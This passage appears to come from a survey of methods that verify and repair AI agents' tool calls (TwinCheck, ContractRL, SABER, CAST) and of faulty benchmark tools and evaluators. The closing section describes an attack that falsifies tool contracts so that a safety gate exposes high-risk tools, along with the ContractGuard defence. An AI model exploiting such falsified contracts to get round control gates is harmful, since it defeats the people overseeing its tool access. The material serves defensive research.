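Dai and Huang tested TwinCheck, which replaces an agent's calls, with GPT-5.6 Sol on 159 multi-turn tasks from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use. They recorded each run once and replayed it unchanged up to the first replacement, so chance differences before that point couldn't affect the result. TwinCheck raised success from 45.3% to 58.5%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 8.2 to 18.8 points. It fixed 21 tasks that had failed and caused no successful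 task to fail. When the same evidence was instead used to prompt the agent to revise its own action, success rose by only about one point.

Another 160 tasks brought the total to 37 tasks rescued and none ruined. Dai and Huang ran this second set only because the first had gone well, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

All 37 rescues removed the same call, `releaseBrakePedal`. In one task, the user asks the agent to start a car's engine to check the fuel. The agent presses the brake pedal, starts the engine and then tries to release the pedal. BFCL's reference solution leaves the pedal pressed, so deleting the last call turns a failure into a success. Dai and Huang acknowledge that releasing the brake isn't necessarily wrong. The result is good evidence that a simple rule against unrequested reversals fixes this habit, but it tells us very little about other errors. The outdated-value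 rule led to one replacement, which didn't rescue the task.

The verifier approved all 71 twins it received, so all 3,665 recorded decisions would have been the same without it. Its comparison added about nine seconds to each replacement. The test can't show whether the verifier would stop a bad twin.

TwinCheck ruined no tasks because it changed none of the 149 successful runs. All 71 replacements happened in runs that would have failed anyway, and 34 of those runs still failed. Its triggers were selective on these tasks, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when TwinCheck changes a run that was going well.

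An exploratory study in the same paper gives a better idea of the danger. A model proposed 195 repairs of many kinds for 361 earlier tasks, and Dai and Huang carried out every repair to see what it would do. The repairs rescued 16 tasks and ruined 10. The best method of selecting repairs kept nine of the rescues and avoided all ten losses, but the researchers had developed it on these same tasks.

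In another test, applying all 76 proposed repairs rescued 35 tasks, each by stopping a brake release. The judges had received labels describing how each repair was built, which they could mistake for the user's wishes. When the researchers removed the labels and had the judges decide again, the judges rejected all 35 helpful repairs. In the main experiment, the verifier also received the reason for each repair, which may partly explain why it approved them all.

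### ContractRL

TwinCheck can delete an entire call. *ContractRL* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to edit individual fields in calls that a validator has already rejected. The model makes these edits with JSON Patch, a standard format for changes to structured data.

Suppose the refund agent passes the amount as the text "42.50 EUR", but `issue_refund` requires a number. The repair would work like this:

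1. The validator rejects the call and reports a type error at `/amount`.
2. An action mask removes every edit that the contract forbids. If the contract protects the quote number, the model cannot change `/quote_number`.
3. The model proposes `{"op": "replace", "path": "/amount", "value": 42.5}`.
4. The validator checks the edited call, and the harness sends it to the tool only if it passes.

In the standard setting, the model has two attempts and at most two edits. It can also abstain, in which case no call runs. A model that regenerated the whole call would have to rewrite the sixteen-digit quote number and might get a digit wrong.

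Training rewards the model for a correct result and penalizes it for unrelated edits, retries, forbidden actions and generated tokens. The success rate was 91.9% after the model learned from examples alone, and this training raised it to 93.8%.

Hu and colleagues then gave four methods the same information about each error and ran them on 192 cases with five random seeds. They counted a result as correct only if the repaired call did the intended job in a simulated environment.

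| Method | Correct results | Tokens generated | Unrelated edits per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractRL | 93.6% | 34.4 | 0.017 |
| Regenerate the whole call | 91.5% | 137.2 | 0.188 |
| Edits learned from examples only | 90.8% | 44.9 | 0.049 |
| Regenerate with constrained decoding | 88.8% | 146.1 | 0.174 |

The lead over full regeneration is about four cases in 192, and the paper gives no confidence interval. The drop in unrelated edits is much larger and matters more for safety. The fourfold reduction in tokens applies only to generated text. In a similar comparison, each prompt contained about 1,100 tokens, so ContractRL reduced the total token count by only about 5%, though it was still roughly twice as fast in the slowest cases.

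The action mask seems to be the most important safeguard. Without it, 26 unsafe calls reached the tools, compared with none for the full system. Without the option to retry or abstain, seven unsafe calls did. Abstaining more often makes the remaining repairs safer. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the model attempted 95% of repairs and got 7.2% of those wrong. At 0.9, it attempted 40% and got 1.7% of those wrong.

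ContractRL also depends heavily on the error report. The share of correct results fell from 93.2% to 77.9% when the report named the wrong field, and to 66.9% when it referred to an outdated schema.

These results apply only partly to errors between calls. Hu and colleagues created the faults by damaging valid calls, so a correct version of each call existed and the validator could usually locate the damage. But an amount in the wrong unit passes the validator, so no repair begins. If the quote has expired, ContractRL could only abstain, because the agent needs to call `quote_refund` again and changing the existing call's values won't help.

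In one test, results were fully correct for 93.2% of one-call tasks, 82.9% of three-call tasks and 64.6% of eight-call tasks. If the errors had been independent, the eight-call figure would have been about 57%. Repairing each call separately evidently does not stop errors from compounding in long tasks.

### SABER

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reserve extra scrutiny for calls that change something, such as those that issue a refund or cancel a booking. They compared Tau-bench runs with reference solutions and counted the extra or missing state-changing and read-only calls in each run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing call cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each read-only call. A 96% cut in the odds would lower a 75% chance of success to about 11%.

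Tau-bench's scoring accounts for part of this gap. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, and an unnecessary booking changes the database while an unnecessary search doesn't. Real work is similar, since a needless refund does more harm than a needless lookup. State-changing calls make up only 14–18% of steps, so checking all of them is practical.

Before a state-changing call, SABER uses a second model to restate the call in plain language and ask the user to confirm it. The second model also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and condenses the earlier conversation so that old details don't distract the agent. If the user objects, the agent chooses a new action itself. That action runs without another check, so a faulty revision could get through.

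In the refund example, SABER would ask the customer to confirm a €4,250 refund for a kettle. The question would expose the unit error, but the customer would benefit from saying yes.

The researchers also found wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions in Tau-bench, and published a corrected version. Each cell gives the success rate without SABER, then with it.

| Tasks | Qwen3-Thinking-235B | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
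|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3% → 63.3% | 45.3% → 62.6% | 51.3% → 56.0% |
| Retail, original | 64.3% → 71.6% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 73.3% → 78.3% |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5% → 78.2% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
| Retail, corrected | 66.9% → 77.7% | 81.4% → 83.0% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

Qwen3-Thinking gained most overall, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost slightly on one set of retail tasks. (The paper's text credits GPT-5 with a gain of 3.1 points on the original retail tasks, but its results table shows a loss of 0.6.)

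With Qwen3-Thinking on the corrected airline tasks, reminders alone raised success from 58.0% to 68.0%, confirmation alone to 68.7%, and the full system to 78.7%. On the corrected retail tasks, reminders alone reached 80.8% and confirmation alone 80.5%, but the full system reached only 77.7%. That difference is three or four tasks out of 115 and may be chance, but the results don't support using reminders and confirmation together in retail.

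The confirmation step probably looks better here than it would in practice. The simulated user was Claude Sonnet 4, which had the task's instructions and answered every question. Real customers may approve a request without reading it.

### CAST

A verifier can also help before deployment, by producing lessons for the agent. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, turn criticism into training data in three stages:

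1. Qwen3-32B attempts 500 Tau-bench retail tasks five times each.
2. A group of larger models labels every action as valid or faulty and explains why. They look for invented information, broken rules and wrong tools, and they can consult the correct solution.
3. A small critic learns to reproduce these labels and explanations from only what the agent could know at that step. It then reviews new attempts at the tasks, and the successful ones become training data for a small agent.

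The finished agent can work alone or with the critic, which sends faulty calls back to the agent with an explanation. The table gives the success rate on a single attempt, followed by the estimated chance that four attempts at the same task all succeed.

| Agent | Retail: one attempt / all four | Airline: one attempt / all four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.2% / 6.1% | 32.5% / 24.0% |
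| Qwen3-4B, trained on successful runs | 27.6% / 12.2% | 13.5% / 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, CAST | 26.1% / 16.5% | 19.0% / 12.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, CAST with critic | 28.3% / 9.6% | 27.5% / 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 14.1% / 5.2% | 13.5% / 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on successful runs | 27.6% / 12.2% | 14.0% / 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAST | 30.0% / 14.8% | 9.5% / 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAST with critic | 29.8% / 13.0% | 20.5% / 12.0% |

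The fairest way to measure what the criticism adds is to compare CAST with training on ordinary successful runs. On retail tasks, CAST raised the chance of four successes in a row by 4.3 and 2.6 percentage points over that baseline, or about five and three tasks. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from training on successful runs. Both kinds of training made the 4B model worse on airline tasks, which it had not been trained on.

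The study also shows that an untrained critic can do harm. Qwen3-32B completed an average of 31.7% of tasks across four domains without a critic, but only 22.8% with GPT-4.1 as the critic. GPT-4.1 objected to about two-thirds of the valid actions, causing needless revisions, while the trained 4B critic objected to about 18%. With the trained critic, single-attempt success was almost unchanged at 31.8%, and the chance of four successes rose from 11.5% to 15.9%. GPT-4.1 is an old model by 2026 standards, and a current one might judge better.

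The paper reports a larger gain in consistency for the 8B critic, to 19.5%. But the four domain scores behind that average are identical to those of a different agent, the CAST-trained Qwen3-8B, so one set is probably a copying error.

### Who chooses the new call?

| System | What triggers a repair | Who chooses the new call | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinCheck | One of three patterns in the record | A fixed rule, or a model if no rule applies | No ruined tasks in the main tests; 10 when every proposal in a broader set ran |
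| ContractRL | A validator rejects the call | A trained model, limited to permitted edits | 0.017 unrelated edits per case |
| SABER | The call would change something | The agent, after the user answers | Success fell by 0.6 and 1.3 points in two comparisons |
| CAST, with critic | A trained critic objects | The agent, after reading the criticism | The critics wrongly flagged 11–14% of all actions |

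ContractRL changes only calls that have already failed a check, so it has the least opportunity to do harm. The others can interfere with a correct call. Of these, only TwinCheck's evaluation counts ruined tasks separately from rescued ones. SABER's five-point gain for Claude Sonnet 4 on the original retail tasks could therefore mean that it rescued 5% of tasks and ruined none, or rescued 15% and ruined 10%.

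Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention before deploying it. A pilot of that size would reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but it could easily miss a smaller problem. If an agent succeeds on 45 of the 50 tasks without the verifier, and the verifier makes 3% of such tasks fail, there is about a one-in-four chance that none of the 45 will fail in the pilot. For an agent that issues refunds, each such failure could be a payment that no compensating action can recover.

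## What if the contract or the verifier is wrong?

Every repair system needs a standard for judging calls, such as a schema, a set of rules or a reference solution. If the standard is wrong, the verifier will reject good calls or approve bad ones, usually every time the same case comes up. Three faults can cause this.

| Fault | In the refund example | How to find or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The contract doesn't match the tool | The documentation of `issue_refund` promises to reject expired quotes, but the tool pays them | Test the tool against its documentation |
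| The verifier checks the wrong thing | The verifier confirms that a payment exists but ignores the amount | Compare its verdicts with those of people |
| Someone has falsified the contract | An outsider edits the contract to hide that the tool pays out money | Compare the contract with a trusted copy |

### Tools that break their own documentation

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (September 2026), Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang looked for mismatches between contracts and tools in four benchmarks. They reported on 34 simulated tools that are supposed to change something: 19 from Tau2-bench, 7 from AgentDojo (a security test), 5 from MM-ToolSandbox and 3 from MedAgentBench, which simulates medical records.

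The researchers first wrote a contract for each tool from what the agent can see, such as the tool's description, its schema and the messages it returns. A person or a language model turned each promise into a clause, which is a condition that a program can test, and quoted the exact words it came from. A validator then confirmed that those words appear at the cited place in the code. The researchers excluded clauses that rest only on a developer's comment or on their own judgement from the main findings.

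Simulated tools always leave something out. The researchers treat an omission as a defect unless the agent is told about it. A note in the source code isn't enough, because the agent never reads it.

The tool `refuel_data`, from Tau2-bench, adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. The audit tested it as follows:

1. The tool's description promises a check: "Line status must be Active".
2. The matching clause requires the line to have the status `Active`. If it doesn't, the tool must return an error and change nothing.
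3. The checker starts a fresh copy of the simulated phone company, records its state and looks for a line that breaks the condition. It finds L1009, which is suspended.
4. It asks the tool to add 40 GB to that line and records the state again.
5. The tool reports success. The line has gained 40 GB, and the customer has a new bill for $80.

The lines that would enforce the rule are commented out in the source code. An agent that relied on the promised check would bill a customer for data on a suspended line.

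The audit also found these mismatches:

| Benchmark | Tool | What the agent is told | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Any change to a record | The request was "executed successfully" | No record changes |
| AgentDojo | `reserve_car_rental` | The booking has an end time | The success message includes the end time, but the stored booking doesn't |
| AgentDojo | `update_scheduled_transaction` | The agent can change whether a payment recurs | The tool can switch this on but not off |
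| AgentDojo | `invite_user_to_slack` | The invitation goes to an email address | The code never uses the address |
| AgentDojo | `cancel_calendar_event` | The event disappears from the calendar | The event still appears in listings |
| MM-ToolSandbox | `venmo_social` | The agent can choose how to sort a list | The tool ignores the choice |

For AgentDojo, Bellibatlu and colleagues then tested all 25 tools that change something, and at least 5 did not behave as described. They don't give a failure rate for the other benchmarks, partly because they chose two of them for defects they already knew about.

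These defects matter most for scores in MedAgentBench. Its paper states that requests to change a record never reach the simulated record system, but the agent isn't told this. The grader accepts the tool's success message as evidence. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71% across 12 models, therefore measure whether the agent sent the right request. That is still useful to know, but no patient's record changed. An agent that read the record back would find its change missing and might send the request again.

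The defect in `refuel_data` may have affected no published score, because none of the benchmark's reference solutions adds data to an inactive line. To test the evaluator, the researchers altered 1,120 reference solutions so that each suspended the line, added the data and then resumed it. The evaluator passed all 1,120 runs with the faulty tool and failed all 1,120 with a repaired one. These runs followed a fixed script, whereas a real agent could have read the repaired tool's error, resumed the line and tried again. The experiment shows that the evaluator can't detect this defect, but it doesn't show how often an agent would encounter it.

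A clean result from the checker is weak evidence that a tool has no faults. When the researchers planted 51 faults in real tools, the checker detected 11 and missed 33, and the other 7 tests were inconclusive. In 29 of the 33 misses, a clause covered the fault but no test call exposed it, though some of these faults may have had no effect. The checker's alarms are more reliable. All 25 alarms on planted faults were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases that the researchers designed to look like defects. People found most of the original defects by reading the source code.

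The same problem affects any verifier that takes its contracts from documentation. If Contract2Tool inferred a contract from the description of `refuel_data`, the contract would contain the same false claim, and only a trace with a suspended line could reveal the error.

### Evaluators that disagree with people

A benchmark's evaluator is also a verifier, since it checks whether a finished run met the task's conditions. In July 2026, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues published *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, in which three experts reviewed complete records of 496 tasks and their verdicts were compared with the benchmarks' official ones. The agent was Kimi-K2.6 on Tau2-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other benchmarks.

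| Benchmark | How it decides | Tasks | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-bench | Compares databases and checks the agent's statements | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | A model judges the claims in the answer | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Compares calls and the simulator's state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the whole run | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Total | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

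In one Tau2-bench task, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. The evaluator failed the run because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was cancelling. (The paper describes its Tau2-bench sample as retail tasks, so it is unclear how a flight task came to be in it.)

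The opposite error occurred when a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The evaluator passed the run because the database was unchanged, as expected, but the experts judged it a failure. The task's authors may have wanted the agent to refuse the return, in which case the dispute is about the right answer rather than how to check it.

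This family of benchmarks has long rewarded agents for doing nothing. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that the original Tau-bench marked an agent that did nothing as correct on 38% of airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* entry for those tasks lists known faults in 24 of the 50. HAL also offers a cleaned version that leaves out tasks whose answer key breaks the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight that can't be cancelled under that policy.

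The 18.5% figure depends on the mix of benchmarks and on results from only one agent per benchmark, so it isn't a general error rate. Vaghasiya and Bhat work for the company CoreThink AI, and their paper promotes an alternative benchmark, Tool-Veritas. But the examples are specific enough for others to check, and the two audits found different kinds of fault in Tau2-bench. The experts examined its verdicts, while Bellibatlu and colleagues examined its tools.

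### What happens to small differences

Evaluator errors don't necessarily change which model comes out ahead. Let s be an agent's true success rate, f the share of its correct runs that the evaluator fails, and g the share of its failed runs that the evaluator passes. The reported score is

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g.

If two models have the same f and the same g, the reported gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − g. With f = 0.15 and g = 0.10, a true gap of 4 points would be reported as 3. Error rates of this size, when they are the same for both models, make a difference harder to detect but don't reverse it.

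Errors that affect one model more than another are more harmful because they can create a gap between the models' scores or greatly enlarge one. Tool-Veritas greatly enlarged a gap even though its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 runs (95.5%). It passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 of 70 tasks and GPT-4o mini on 58, a gap of eight tasks. According to the experts, the correct figures were 66 and 64, a gap of two. All six errors for this pair were GPT-4o mini runs that Tool-Veritas failed and the experts passed.

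Repair methods face the same risk, since a method can score higher by fitting the evaluator. For example, TwinCheck's entire gain on BFCL would disappear if the evaluator accepted either position of the brake pedal. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that BFCL fails runs over details of the simulator's state that are irrelevant to the task, though they don't mention the pedal.

A faulty benchmark can make a repair look better or worse than it is. When SABER corrected Tau-bench's airline tasks, the measured gain shrank for GPT-5 and grew for Qwen3-Thinking.

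Random variation adds to these errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, slightly more than the 4.7 points expected if every task had the same independent chance of success. The experiment can't separate the variation caused by the agent, which behaves differently each time, from the variation caused by the evaluator, in which a model writes new criteria for each task on every run.

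At that level of noise, two models with one run each would have to differ by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about nine runs per model. But repeated runs can't correct a wrong answer key, because the same correct answer would fail every time. Many of the gains from verifiers and repairs are only a few points, so people also need to review a sample of the verdicts.

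Reviewing a verdict means deciding whether the agent or the task was at fault. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model reads the transcript, the policy and the answer key of each failed airline run. If the agent clearly broke an explicit rule, the failure stands. Otherwise, the model checks whether the agent reasonably followed the user's instructions. *Verifying the Verifiers* points out that the distinction also matters in training, where a faulty task penalizes the agent for correct behaviour.

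### Passing one check and failing the next

An agent can use a verifier correctly and still produce something that a later check rejects. *Trace-Level Failure Boundaries for Engineering Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, studies this with link budgets, which are calculations of how much of a radio signal's transmitted power reaches the receiver. The agent writes each budget in SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems, and can call a verification tool as it works.

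A program labels whether the agent called the tool and whether it used the result. Fixed checks then examine the finished document. Together, these steps distinguish an agent that ignored the tool from one that used the right result but recorded it in a form the final check couldn't accept. The paper traces failures to ambiguous schemas, mismatches between the document and what the audit examines, and outdated values in the agent's memory.

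Suppose an agent calculates a signal margin of 6 decibels, changes the antenna and recalculates the margin as 3 decibels. If it then copies the old figure from memory into the document, the document will be wrong even though both tool calls were correct.

To find out what repairs such failures, the researchers froze the failed documents and gave different kinds of feedback to the agent, which had no access to the tool. Isolating suspect values from memory helped, within limits. More text from the verifier did not always help, and *Outcome Monitors* likewise found no clear benefit from more diagnostic detail.

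The paper treats success in its simplest test as weak evidence because the agent's tool and the final verifier use the same physics. If the shared formula left out a source of signal loss, both would give the same wrong margin. Likewise, a verifier that recalculated a refund from the same old copy of the order as `quote_refund` would confirm the extra €10. *RAC* (2026), a system for engineering tasks, instead uses checkers independent of the tools that produce the design. An independent checker can expose an error in the tool, but not an error in the requirements they share.

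### Falsified contracts

The errors described so far are accidental, but someone can also falsify a contract deliberately. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026), from the developers of Contract2Tool, examines a gate that hides high-risk tools unless the task requires them and the necessary authorization is present. The agent can't call a hidden tool, even if it obeys a malicious instruction. But the gate's only information about a tool is its contract. If the declared effects are false, the gate may reveal a tool it should hide, even if nobody has deceived the agent.

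The protection depends on accurate contracts as much as on the gate's rules. The declared effects and requirements matter more than the risk label because the gate uses them to determine which tools are relevant to the task. Making the gate more cautious about risk did not solve the problem.

Their defence, ContractGuard, checks the contracts before the gate reads them and the tools after they run:

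- **Signed origin.** ContractGuard accepts a contract only if a trusted party has signed it. Otherwise it uses a trusted copy, or removes the tool if it has none.
- **Comparison with the trusted copy.** It restores any requirement, effect, risk label or authorization rule that differs.
- **Check of actual effects.** After a tool runs, it discards any effect that the contract didn't declare, so the gate can't rely on that effect in later decisions.

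Iyer and Suresh Babu tested every falsification their model allows on a registry of 100 simulated tools. Some succeeded against each partial version of ContractGuard, but none did when all three protections were active. Six hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same result in a smaller test. When the contracts had not been falsified, ContractGuard removed no legitimate tools and didn't reduce task success.

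A system that restores every altered field from a trusted copy should defeat alterations to those fields, so complete success is less surprising than it sounds. The exhaustive search was still useful because it exposed a gap in an earlier version that checked fewer fields. The simulation doesn't measure the delay or engineering work that signatures and checks would add in practice.

ContractGuard gives no protection if an attacker can change the trusted copy or forge a trusted signature. It also checks a tool's actual effects only after the tool runs, which is too late to recall an email or reverse a payment, so irreversible actions need a control before they run, such as a dry run or human confirmation. A contract can also be wrong even if the right person signed it. For example, the description of `refuel_data` could have a valid signature and match the trusted copy exactly, and the tool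 would still add data to a suspended line.
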